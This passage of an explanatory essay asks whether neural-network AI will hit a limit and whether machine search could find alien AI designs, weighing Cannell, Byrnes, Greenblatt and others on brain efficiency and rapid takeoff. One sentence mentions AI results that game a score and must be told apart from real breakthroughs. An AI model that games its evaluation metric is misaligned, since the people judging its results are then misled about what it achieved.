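# Will brain-like AI reach a limit of knowledge and discover designs people could not have imagined?

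## What the question asks

Most of today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, computer programs made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells. They include the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect neural networks to reach a limit that more data and bigger computers will not overcome. Some also expect machines to get past that limit by discovering designs for AI that no human researcher would have proposed. If they are right, a forecast that extends the present trend could miss the biggest change in it.

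The question combines several claims, and the words "brain-like", "limit" and "alien" can each mean more than one thing. Separating these claims and meanings requires knowing roughly what a neural network does.

### How a neural network learns

A unit in such a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, and adds up the results. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed this weighted sum in 1943 as a model of nerve cells, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Their unit output a 1 or a 0, while modern units apply some other simple function to the sum. The network learns by changing its weights.

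A unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 0.25, without the extra function, outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the unit misses by 1, and the usual measure of error, the square of the miss, is also 1. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the error would change if each weight grew a little, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The slope is −2 × miss × input, which gives −2 for the first weight and −4 for the second. With a step size of 0.05, the weights rise to 0.6 and 0.45. The new output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.5, and the squared error drops from 1 to 0.25. Another round brings the output to 1.75.

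Real networks stack units in layers, and a weight deep inside affects the output only through many other units. Backpropagation calculates the slopes for those weights by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that networks with a hidden layer (units between input and output) could use this method to learn tasks that are impossible for networks without one. The programmer supplies examples, a measure of error and the layout of the network, but does not write the rule that the network ends up following.

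Present systems descend from the perceptron, a network for interpreting images that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957. Only its last set of weights could change. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described its limitations in 1969, and funding was scarce for years afterward. Backpropagation revived the field, and in the 2000s Hinton and others found ways to train networks of many layers, an approach now called deep learning. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, in 2017. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Academy's companion text for the public, notes that the physicist John Hopfield's 1982 memory network had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. An LLM can have more than a trillion such numbers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, date from 2024. Much of their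 recent progress comes from trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer.

A transformer represents each word of a text as a list of numbers. In an operation called attention, it computes a score for each earlier word, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and blends the earlier words' numbers into the current word's in those proportions. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a well-trained network can blend mostly the numbers for "cup" into those for "it". Gradient descent sets the weights that produce the scores by reducing an error, which is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the word that came next. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

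### What "brain-like" can mean

AI may resemble the brain in its units and wiring. A neural network's units stand in for nerve cells and its connections for synapses. The convolutional networks long used for images descend from the Nobel-winning work of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, through Kunihiko Fukushima's "neocognitron". The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, in *No human could do that* (2022), that a computer's architecture "is completely different from the brain". This doesn't really conflict with the likeness, because he was talking about the machine and a neural network is software running on it.

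AI could also be brain-like in its learning rule. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when the two cells it joins are repeatedly active together. That rule depends only on the activity of the two cells, whereas backpropagation needs an error carried back from the network's output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents Hebb's idea as still one of the basic rules of training, but that description fits Hopfield's network much better than an LLM. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward, offers a closer match between AI and the brain. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described a version called temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, and researchers later recognised the same procedure in the brain's dopamine system.

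A network could also resemble the brain in neither respect and still encode the world in a similar way, because it has modelled the same world. The likeness would then be in its learned representations, meaning the patterns of activity that stand for things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such hypothesis, that features shared by many separately trained networks are especially likely to match human neural responses.

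People who seem to disagree about whether AI is brain-like are often answering different questions. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the brain a neural network but grants that deep learning is not exactly analogous to it. The AI researcher Jakub Pachocki, whom Pierucci and colleagues cite, calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because of the process that produces it.

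### Where a limit could come from

The most obvious possible limit is data. LLMs get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, and according to Transformer, later rounds of reinforcement learning refine how they reason without teaching them about the world from scratch. More text of the same kind will not provide knowledge that nobody has written down and that does not follow from what people have written, but experiments might.

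A limit can also come from a network's design, and one historical example can be proved. A unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold cannot be made to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so the threshold cannot be below 0. Either input alone must switch the unit on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No weights work, so more training examples would not help. Adding a hidden layer solves the problem. People devised that fix, and the result was still a neural network, which is a reason for some caution about treating a limit of one layout as a limit of all neural networks.

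The modern claims of this kind are arguments, not proofs. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded the startup Unreasonable Labs, told the news site Transformer that an LLM is like "a very, very dense net" that always has small holes in it. He argues that a model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but cannot form new concepts.

People tend to forget that the search for ideas has a limited reach. A better design may exist, and present computers may be able to run it, but it won't be found if no person or program looks in the right place. Architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains them and scores them, only covers a space that people have defined. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, point out that building prior knowledge into that space makes the search easier but introduces a human bias, which may rule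 out building blocks beyond current human knowledge. A later survey of a thousand papers, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), describes the opposite choice, in which more primitive building blocks make the search longer but could produce something truly novel.

### How alien a design can be

At a minimum, an "alien design" is a working design that nobody had proposed before. Even this is hard to establish. Unreasonable Labs says its system, asked to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, came up with a scale-covered lattice like a butterfly's wing. But scientists had been publishing on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, and when the reporter from Transformer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, it produced a design that looked similar to their untrained eyes.

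A stronger meaning is that people were unlikely to propose the design. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measure this in *The Alien Space of Science*. They reduced 16,068 papers on LLMs to 273 recurring ideas. One network, trained on which ideas appear together in papers, gives any combination a coherence score C. Another, trained on the past work of 39,791 authors, estimates how close any group of them is to the combination. The negative of that estimate is the combination's unavailability U. After putting both scores on a common scale, they rank combinations by (1 − β)C + βU, where β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the search favors combinations researchers would be unlikely to pursue.

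To test the scores, they built everything from data before 2025 and compared the results with papers from 2025. Picking under 1% of the candidates recovered that year's combinations at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, the figure was much lower, at 3.24 times chance with unavailability weighted in. The method seems to find something, but human researchers published the recovered combinations themselves soon after the cut-off. All 273 ideas also came from human papers, so a combination that is unlikely to be proposed is not necessarily beyond human imagination.

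In the strongest sense, a design people could not have imagined is one they could not understand even with it in front of them. The design of today's networks, meaning their layout and training procedure, fits in a textbook, but the weights that training produces are hard to interpret. Pierucci and colleagues argue that LLMs may already use internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, so an investigator could locate one, switch it on and off and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. Part of their argument is mathematical. All finite descriptions can be put in one infinite numbered list, but the possible ways of grouping the states of an idealised network cannot, so some groupings have no description. A real network, however, runs on a computer with finitely many states, so every grouping of them has a finite description. The remaining concern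 is that some descriptions may be too long or too foreign for people to grasp. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models rely on any such distinctions is an empirical question.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), an essay on a University of Chicago site about existential risk, argues that AI is unlikely to develop incomprehensible ideas about everyday objects, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than the features people already use. It argues that such ideas are very likely in mathematics and basic theory, where people keep replacing their own concepts. New designs for learning machines would presumably fall on the theoretical side. If so, people could have trouble checking them. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, warns that human cognitive limits could become a serious obstacle to judging what machines find.

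### The argument in five premises

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Different people have made parts of it, and assembled it runs like this:

1. Present AI shares a basic design with the brain.
2. Systems of that design meet a limit.
3. Machine search can reach designs that people would not propose.
4. Some of those designs are far better than present ones.
5. Transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution, would therefore come sooner, more abruptly or less predictably than trends suggest.

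The closest thing to a complete version is a speculation, reported at the end of Transformer's article, that LLMs might fall short of general intelligence and yet become good enough at research to invent their own successors. In *AI-GAs*, an earlier source for premise 3, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) wrote that building AI by hand would be "limited by our imagination" and proposed algorithms that would search automatically for network designs, learning rules and training environments. His existence proof is evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind using an enormous amount of computation. Evolution shows that blind search can find a powerful design, but because the design it found was a brain, it doesn't show that such a search will find something unlike one.

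The argument loses little without premise 1, because networks that resemble the brain only on the surface could still have a limit of their own. Where the likeness does hold, it counts against premise 2. The brain supports general intelligence, so a design that shared whatever matters in the brain should be able to reach at least human level. The limit would have to lie above that level or in some respect where networks and brains differ. If it came from such a difference, the obvious repair would be to make AI more like the brain, which is the opposite of an alien design.

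Premise 2 may be false, because the article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Premises 3 and 4 could still be true, since a new design can be better than the old one even if the old one is still improving. Clune thinks automated search is more likely to reach general AI first, but he gives hand-built AI a chance and never claims that it is stuck.

A limit would give the leading laboratories a motive to try a new paradigm (a different basic approach). *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that they will not risk one while larger scale still improves results. They may be more open to alternatives than that, as OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Relying heavily on premise 2 also creates a problem for premise 3, because the machine searching for a new paradigm may well be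 an LLM. If LLMs cannot have new ideas, as Cao believes, they cannot invent their own replacement. The argument therefore needs a limit that leaves LLMs able to do research. For example, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, says that a model that cannot keep learning after deployment might still invent a way to do so, "because it's a researcher".

Marblestone doubts this will happen soon because he expects LLMs to find it too hard to leave the current paradigm, in which case premise 3 would fail on its own. Artiles and colleagues give a reason to take this doubt seriously, which is that LLMs prompted for novel ideas tend to recombine fashionable ones. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues instead that, in computer design, reasoning models are more likely than human architects to find paradigm shifts, because few people know information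 theory, control theory and statistical mechanics together. It cites Go and chess, where automated search did find new ways to play. The analogy looks weaker than the paper suggests, because a game of Go has a clear result and takes little time or compute, while finding out whether a new basic design for AI is better may take a large training run. The paper concedes that something like quantum computing might need physical insights that reasoning within digital logic cannot supply.

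Machines may also reach strange designs that are not much good. In the ranking that Artiles and colleagues use, raising β to 1 often sacrifices plausibility. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI surprising its users, credits AI with quantum-optics experiments that at first looked impossible, but still leaves human experts to tell a breakthrough from a trick that games the score. As of August 2026, *Quo Vadis?* counted no AI discovery comparable to the most transformative in the history of science. Premise 4 probably doesn't need a discovery that large, since the transformer changed AI without being comparable to the Copernican revolution.

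Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, premise 5 can be false. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that a new paradigm will start wherever LLMs stop working and continue at the same rate, as earlier ones did. The discovery would then keep progress on its existing trend, and a forecaster who had never heard of it could predict just as accurately by extending the trend line. Premise 5 holds only if the new design brings a bigger or faster jump than earlier paradigm changes did.

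## The case that capable AI will stay brain-like

Some people doubt that a jump in AI capability will come from an unfamiliar design. The brain is the only known system with general intelligence, and the approach to AI that borrowed most from it has far outperformed the others. They think machines may well find better designs than today's, but that the new designs will closely resemble the old ones.

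### A common ancestor

Scott Alexander gives a simple version of the case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with the first neural networks near the root and today's chatbots close together on one late branch. Anyone who says general AI needs a new paradigm has to say where on this tree the new paradigm would branch off. Alexander thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, because that is a reasonable way to implement the brain's kind of learning on a computer.

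Even the alternatives that two well-known critics of LLMs have in mind would use deep learning, as ChatGPT does. By Alexander's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may come from deep learning without LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else.

The brain proves that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but it doesn't rule out other designs. Because nobody knows of another design that works, the brain gives engineers a reason to expect neural networks to reach general intelligence first. That reason gets weaker once general AI exists and can look for designs for its own successors.

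### Parallels with the cortex

The mathematician David Mumford goes further than Alexander in *The Astonishing Convergence of AI and the Human Brain* (2020). His impression is that all future AI will be driven to use structures similar to the brain's, possibly with some enhancements. He was struck by how often AI had improved by becoming more like the brain.

One of his examples is how information is stored. Recordings from the brain's higher visual areas suggested that each thing a person can recognise is represented by a pattern across a large population of cells. Neuroscientists had once hoped to find a separate cell for each thing, such as one that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Google researchers made a similar move in language software in 2013, when they began to represent each word by a list of hundreds of numbers. Words that often occur near each other got similar lists.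 The list for "queen" was close to the list for "king", but closer to the list for "woman" than to the list for "man".

Brains and neural networks can also get much larger with little change in design. A mouse has about 13 million neurons in its cortex (the brain's outer layer) and a human has about 16 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many, yet the cell types, layers and main areas are almost the same. The 12-weight network that Mumford likes to train for live audiences learns by essentially the same gradient descent as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion weights. Few human organisations could grow that much without a redesign.

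The parallel between the transformer and the brain is much less certain. Attention multiplies signals from different words, while an ordinary artificial unit only adds up its inputs. Mumford points out that real neurons do more than add. A pyramidal cell, the most common kind in the cortex, can have 30,000 synapses, and some of its receptors respond when two inputs coincide, which might amount to multiplying them. He suggests looking for this multiplication, but says there is no consensus on what the cell computes.

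He also expects one difference never to disappear. Neurons send identical pulses whose timing may carry information, while artificial units send numbers. He therefore expects convergence in representations and perhaps in circuits, but not in signals. His view goes beyond listing resemblances because he also says what AI still lacked in 2020, mainly long-term memory and feedback from higher levels of processing to lower ones. If he is right, major advances should keep resembling parts of the brain that engineers had left out.

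### A general learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is not a collection of special-purpose programs for faces, grammar and so on. In his account, genes supply a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest. If the brain were instead made of separate programs, each the result of millions of years of evolution, engineers would have to work out every one, and a brain-like design would not help them much.

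His best evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed the features of visual cortex and processed sight, though less well than normal visual cortex does. Some blind people can find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and scans show that they process these sounds largely in cortex that normally handles vision.

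Cannell also argues that the human genome is too small to specify all of the brain's wiring. Genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand cells, but a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. The human genome has roughly 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. Even at one bit per synapse, a full wiring plan would need more than 16,000 times that. So the genome has to contain rules for building large, repetitive modules, which experience then fills in.

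Cannell mentions some of the evidence on the other side. The same modules appear in the same places in everyone's brain, which suggests that genes determine their location, although the reason could also be that the eyes and ears always connect to the same places. A short genome can also contain a very good starting point, and a learning procedure may be short even if evolution needed an immense search to find it.

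If Cannell is right, the brain and deep learning systems are the same general kind of machine. He wrote in 2015 that simple designs with general learning were "perhaps the only viable path" to general AI, and the LLMs that came later fit that prediction well. They show that this approach can achieve a lot, but not that it is the only one that can lead to general AI.

### The physical cost of thinking

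Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues from physics that the brain is nearly as efficient as conventional hardware can be, so any machine that thinks as well on as little energy will have to resemble it.

The argument starts with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. At room temperature, this is about 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A switch running on so little energy gives the wrong result about half the time, so Cannell allows 0.1 eV for a bit that is wrong about 1% of the time and 1 eV for a reliable one.

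Next he estimates how much energy the brain's wiring uses. He treats a wire as a row of segments about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at 1 eV, and assumes that moving a bit across each segment takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Sending a bit one millimetre, across a million segments, therefore takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, which is close to what wires on real chips use. The brain has around a billion metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ segments, each carrying about 10 bits a second, so its wiring would use about 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

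The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so it performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Cannell compares each operation to between one and ten multiplications. Multiplying to 8-bit precision with analogue signals takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 eV each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ multiplications a second need 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt. The whole brain uses about 10 watts, so it is within roughly a factor of ten of Cannell's limit.

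Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. An equivalent machine running at a million steps a second would need 10 kilowatts, and at a billion steps it would need 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the sun. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train most AI also use energy to move weights, which they store away from the circuits that use them. Moving a brain's worth of weights, about 10¹⁵ bits, over 3 centimetres takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores its weight and computes with it in the same place, and he expects efficient AI hardware to become "neuromorphic", meaning built that way too.

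The last step concerns algorithms. People can recognise an image in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain uses roughly ten to a hundred stages. Networks trained on images develop early layers like those of the visual cortex. Cannell concludes that evolution and engineering reached the same solution because it is near-optimal. In a later exchange under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), he called his case about the brain's software "softer and less quantitative" than his case about its hardware.

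Whether AI could improve suddenly after matching the brain depends on how close the brain is to the physical limit of hardware efficiency. If physics allows hardware a million times more efficient than the brain, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed, AI that had just matched the brain would still have about two decades of hardware progress ahead of it at the usual rate. It might get through that progress much faster by designing its own chips. If the brain is near the limit, AI that matches it has little room left to become more efficient, and further growth depends on building more machines. Cannell expects mostly smooth progress, though he also expects it to transform the world by around 2048.

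### Near the limit, or a million times above it

A calculation in *Brain limits*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, shows how Cannell and Yudkowsky differ by a factor of a million. Merkle found that a nerve impulse uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each one-millimetre jump along a fibre. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy for one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the jump counts as one bit, the nerve uses more than a million times the minimum. If each of the million nanometres in the jump counts as a separate operation, as in Cannell's model, it uses less than twice the minimum.

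Physics does not require the second way of counting. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that moving a bit does not erase it, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. It puts the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 eV, less than a ten-thousandth of Cannell's figure for an analogue one. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), had already said he thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Another physicist, David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), expected nerve signalling to be very far from theoretical limits.

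Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each signal as heat. He thinks reversible computers, which would recover most of that energy, are so far off that hardly anyone works on them. That is a reasonable assumption for a forecast of the next few years, but it makes his argument rest on a judgement about engineering rather than a law of physics. The argument also can't count against alien designs, because it excludes unfamiliar hardware from the start. Outsiders will find the technical claims hard to assess too. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) describes its sponsor as impressed by the analysis but unable to tell whether it was correct.

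### Cheap power and a possible third method

Even if Cannell's limit is right, a machine can waste energy and still be more capable than a brain. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with planes. Birds fly further per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap, and a plane gets from New York to London much faster. The brain evolved when calories were scarce, but a data centre can buy more electricity.

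Cannell agreed that electricity is cheap. He estimated that 1,000 brain-sized AI agents could share 1,000 GPUs and one megawatt, which works out at about $2,000 a year each for power and cooling. But he argued that power would still limit how many such agents the world could run. He also argued that more GPUs would give more copies of a mind, not a faster one, because moving the weights limits each copy's speed. These are limits on the total amount of AI, and we can infer little from them about how clever a single system can be.

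He also told another commenter that by "brain-like" he had mostly meant neuromorphic, which made his prediction "almost a tautology". This is a large concession, because a chip with its memory beside its processors would resemble the brain in its wiring but might run a learning method that no brain has used.

Another objection is that some third method could be far better than both brains and neural networks, even if those two are equally efficient. Cannell thought this unlikely because evolution and engineering had separately arrived at similar designs. But the two searches were not really separate, since engineers got the idea of neural networks from the brain. Cannell anticipated this point and answered that researchers had tried many other approaches. However, they could only try approaches that people could think of, and the dispute is about whether good designs exist beyond those.

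One commenter suggested that such a method might use many steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds a step, a neuron-based brain would take 10 seconds to run 1,000 consecutive steps. That is too slow for spotting a predator, so evolution could hardly have favoured it. A chip can run 1,000 steps in a millionth of a second. The commenter gave the sine function as an example. A program with only two clock cycles to find a sine has to look it up in a giant table, but one with 200 cycles can calculate it using almost no memory. The brain has plenty of memory and little time, so it may have come to rely on the equivalent of giant tables.

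Cannell replied that long chains of steps scale badly, because a large machine working that way spends most of its time fetching data from distant memory. This is a strong reason not to expect a whole mind to work in sequence, but a weaker one against the mixed design the commenter also suggested, a big parallel network with a small, fast serial processor attached. An LLM that writes a program and runs it already resembles this design.

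Cannell also defended his view by setting aside tasks that brains do badly, such as arithmetic. He called these traditional computer science and defined general AI as doing what the brain does efficiently. Another commenter objected that this definition makes AI whatever remains after people have found better methods for everything else. By that definition, a non-brain-like method for discovering laws of physics would not count against Cannell's view, however well it worked.

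### What evolution could not try

Evolution changes animals a little at a time, and each version has to survive. The brain also had to fit through the birth canal and use no more energy than the animal could get from food. An engineer can ignore these limits, and can use copper, which conducts electricity about 100 million times better than the salty fluid in nerve cells. So even if the brain is close to the best possible animal brain, that is weak evidence that it is close to the best possible machine.

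People's abilities differ enormously, though their brains use about the same amount of energy, so most brains can't be running the best available software. Cannell attributed much of the difference to experience and culture, and said that the abilities modern society rewards often need a longer childhood, which evolution did not always favour. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is a reason to think that the most able people are near an upper limit.

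A critic in the same exchange asked why, if going from a chimpanzee-like brain to a human brain about three times as large brought language, another tripling wouldn't bring something just as new. Cannell answered that language was a rare kind of change because it let each generation learn from everyone before it. He argued that a bigger brain would gain more skills, but that size alone would not automatically produce another such change. He may be right, but there has only been one such change to generalise from.

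### How much room is left for better learning

Most of this dispute is about how far AI could surpass the brain before reaching a limit, but the gap between present AI and the brain could matter just as much to anyone worried about sudden leaps. Cannell wrote in *Brain Efficiency* that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, about 1,000 GPUs could train a brain-sized model in a month for around $1 million. A thousand copies learning for a month would gain 83 years of combined experience. The largest training runs since then have used far more computation than that.

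In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, with 10¹⁵ as a central figure. At that central figure, matching a brain over its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, would take about 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI put the largest training run with a published estimate, as of September 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 500 times as many.

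| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Training run divided by lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |

By the central estimate, the run used as much computation as 500 people's brains do in 32 years. Later runs have probably used even more. A method that learned as much per operation as the brain does might produce something as capable as a person with a small fraction of the computation that laboratories already have.

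The comparison leaves out a lot, above all what evolution contributed. A baby starts with a learning procedure, a set of rewards and a brain layout shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas an artificial network starts with random weights and a layout that engineers chose. Counting even a small part of evolution's search as part of the brain's training could erase the brain's advantage, and one version of the "biological anchors" approach to forecasting AI does count that search. But the amount of search evolution needed is mainly a guide to how hard a better method might be to find. Once someone had found one, others could use it without repeating the search, and the size of the genome suggests that the part worth copying could be fairly compact.

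An LLM also learns dozens of languages and something about every profession, so part of the factor of 500 goes toward breadth that no person has. And Carlsmith estimates how many operations would be enough, not the minimum. He compares the task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge, which can show that 100,000 are enough but not how many fewer would also work. If fewer operations are enough, the room for improvement is larger than the table suggests.

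Cannell's figures do not support his claim that AI had already caught up with people in the number of games it needs to master Go. He wrote that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself by playing against itself, reached champion level after 4 million board positions, or 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. But he got the 4 million from 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions a game, that is 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional plays in ten years. The true number of games is uncertain because the program may have reused positions.

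Engineers could close much of the gap between AI and the brain by copying what the brain does differently, and AI could then improve very suddenly while staying brain-like. Even if Cannell is right about all the physics, it only limits how far hardware can surpass the brain, so AI could still catch up with the brain quickly.

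## The case that different methods will overtake present AI

People who expect a new kind of AI to overtake present systems disagree about where it will come from. Some think LLMs lack something that the brain has, and that researchers should find out what it is and build it. Others think automated search will lead to designs unlike any brain. Neuroscientists will probably recognise the winning design if the first group is right, but perhaps nobody will if it comes from automated search.

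### A core that nobody has found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that LLMs lack. People can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help, and by his account LLMs cannot. People do this with basically one brain design, which nobody has to redesign for each new industry. Byrnes expects a single AI design to learn industrial design or robotics as a person would, so that nobody will need to adapt it to each new field. Most LLM-focused researchers instead expect AI systems to take over the work of adapting AI to each field.

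Like Cannell, Byrnes first argues that the core is simple because the cortex has a general learning procedure and a plan short enough to fit in the genome. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning method that no one has discovered yet.

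An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that may have an elegant proof but remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. The suitcase is a weak example because luggage research did not attract billions of dollars. The brain is a much better example because it proves that a method exists, but decades of failed attempts to work out how the cortex learns suggest that the method is hard to find.

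Byrnes guesses that the new method could train an AI to human level with a thousandth of the computation used for the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre GPUs, each running about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in 23 days at full speed, which roughly fits his expectation that training will take a couple of weeks. His guess is bold, though, because Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation a brain does in its first 32 years is fifty times as high. The guess requires a figure near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

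His most unusual estimate is that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. An LLM imitates human text, which makes it useful early but limits it to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in getting an AI to learn language and do useful intellectual work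 this way. Once an AI could do that, he sees no reason for it to stop at human level, and its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

He expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He is much less sure when this will start, and says "probably 5 to 25 years". He also states without argument that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. Someone who rejects that belief could still accept everything he says about the brain, but would have less reason to think a brain-like method will reach superintelligence first.

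### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the best reply in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. His argument doesn't depend on LLMs reaching superintelligence. He argues that developers will have a poor version of the new method before a good one, and that the poor version will need a lot of computation. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

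Developers could also combine an early version with LLMs, so its first benefits might look like another improvement to existing products. And a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, but developing them took many years of research.

Byrnes asks his critics what would keep a promising system below superintelligence for years if extra neurons, speed and copies are all easy to add. Greenblatt answers that inefficiency would. An early system might need to do a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. The supply of chips would limit what it could do until researchers improved its algorithms, which they would have to do step by step.

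He also works through Byrnes's comparison with Go. He places a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. From AlphaZero's training, he estimates a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation, so closing the gap takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best people. If that rate held for the whole gap, closing it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation (10^(5.5/1.2)).

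Whether these multiples would slow anyone down depends on how much hardware the first skilled system needs. A laboratory running one on ten GPUs could easily find 3,000, but a laboratory whose system already filled its largest data centre could not find 300 times as much computing power. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how efficient the first working version will be, which nobody can measure yet. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long run of efficiency gains in LLMs came from their dependence on data and computation, and that brain-like AI would not have a similar run.

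Evolution gives Greenblatt some support. Every step on the way to the human brain had to leave a working animal, which suggests that partial versions of the brain's method are useful. But engineers would not have to copy the parts in the order they evolved, and a machine can do nothing until someone fits the last essential part. If a mixture of LLMs and brain-like methods is only slightly ahead of ordinary LLMs for several years, Byrnes will have been wrong about the speed of the change, though he could still be right about where it comes from.

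### Learning how the world works

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, also thinks that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI, but he has a specific replacement in mind. An article in the publication Transformer illustrates the problem by comparing how much practice people and AI need to drive. The reporter had to log 50 supervised hours before she could get a licence. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make odd mistakes.

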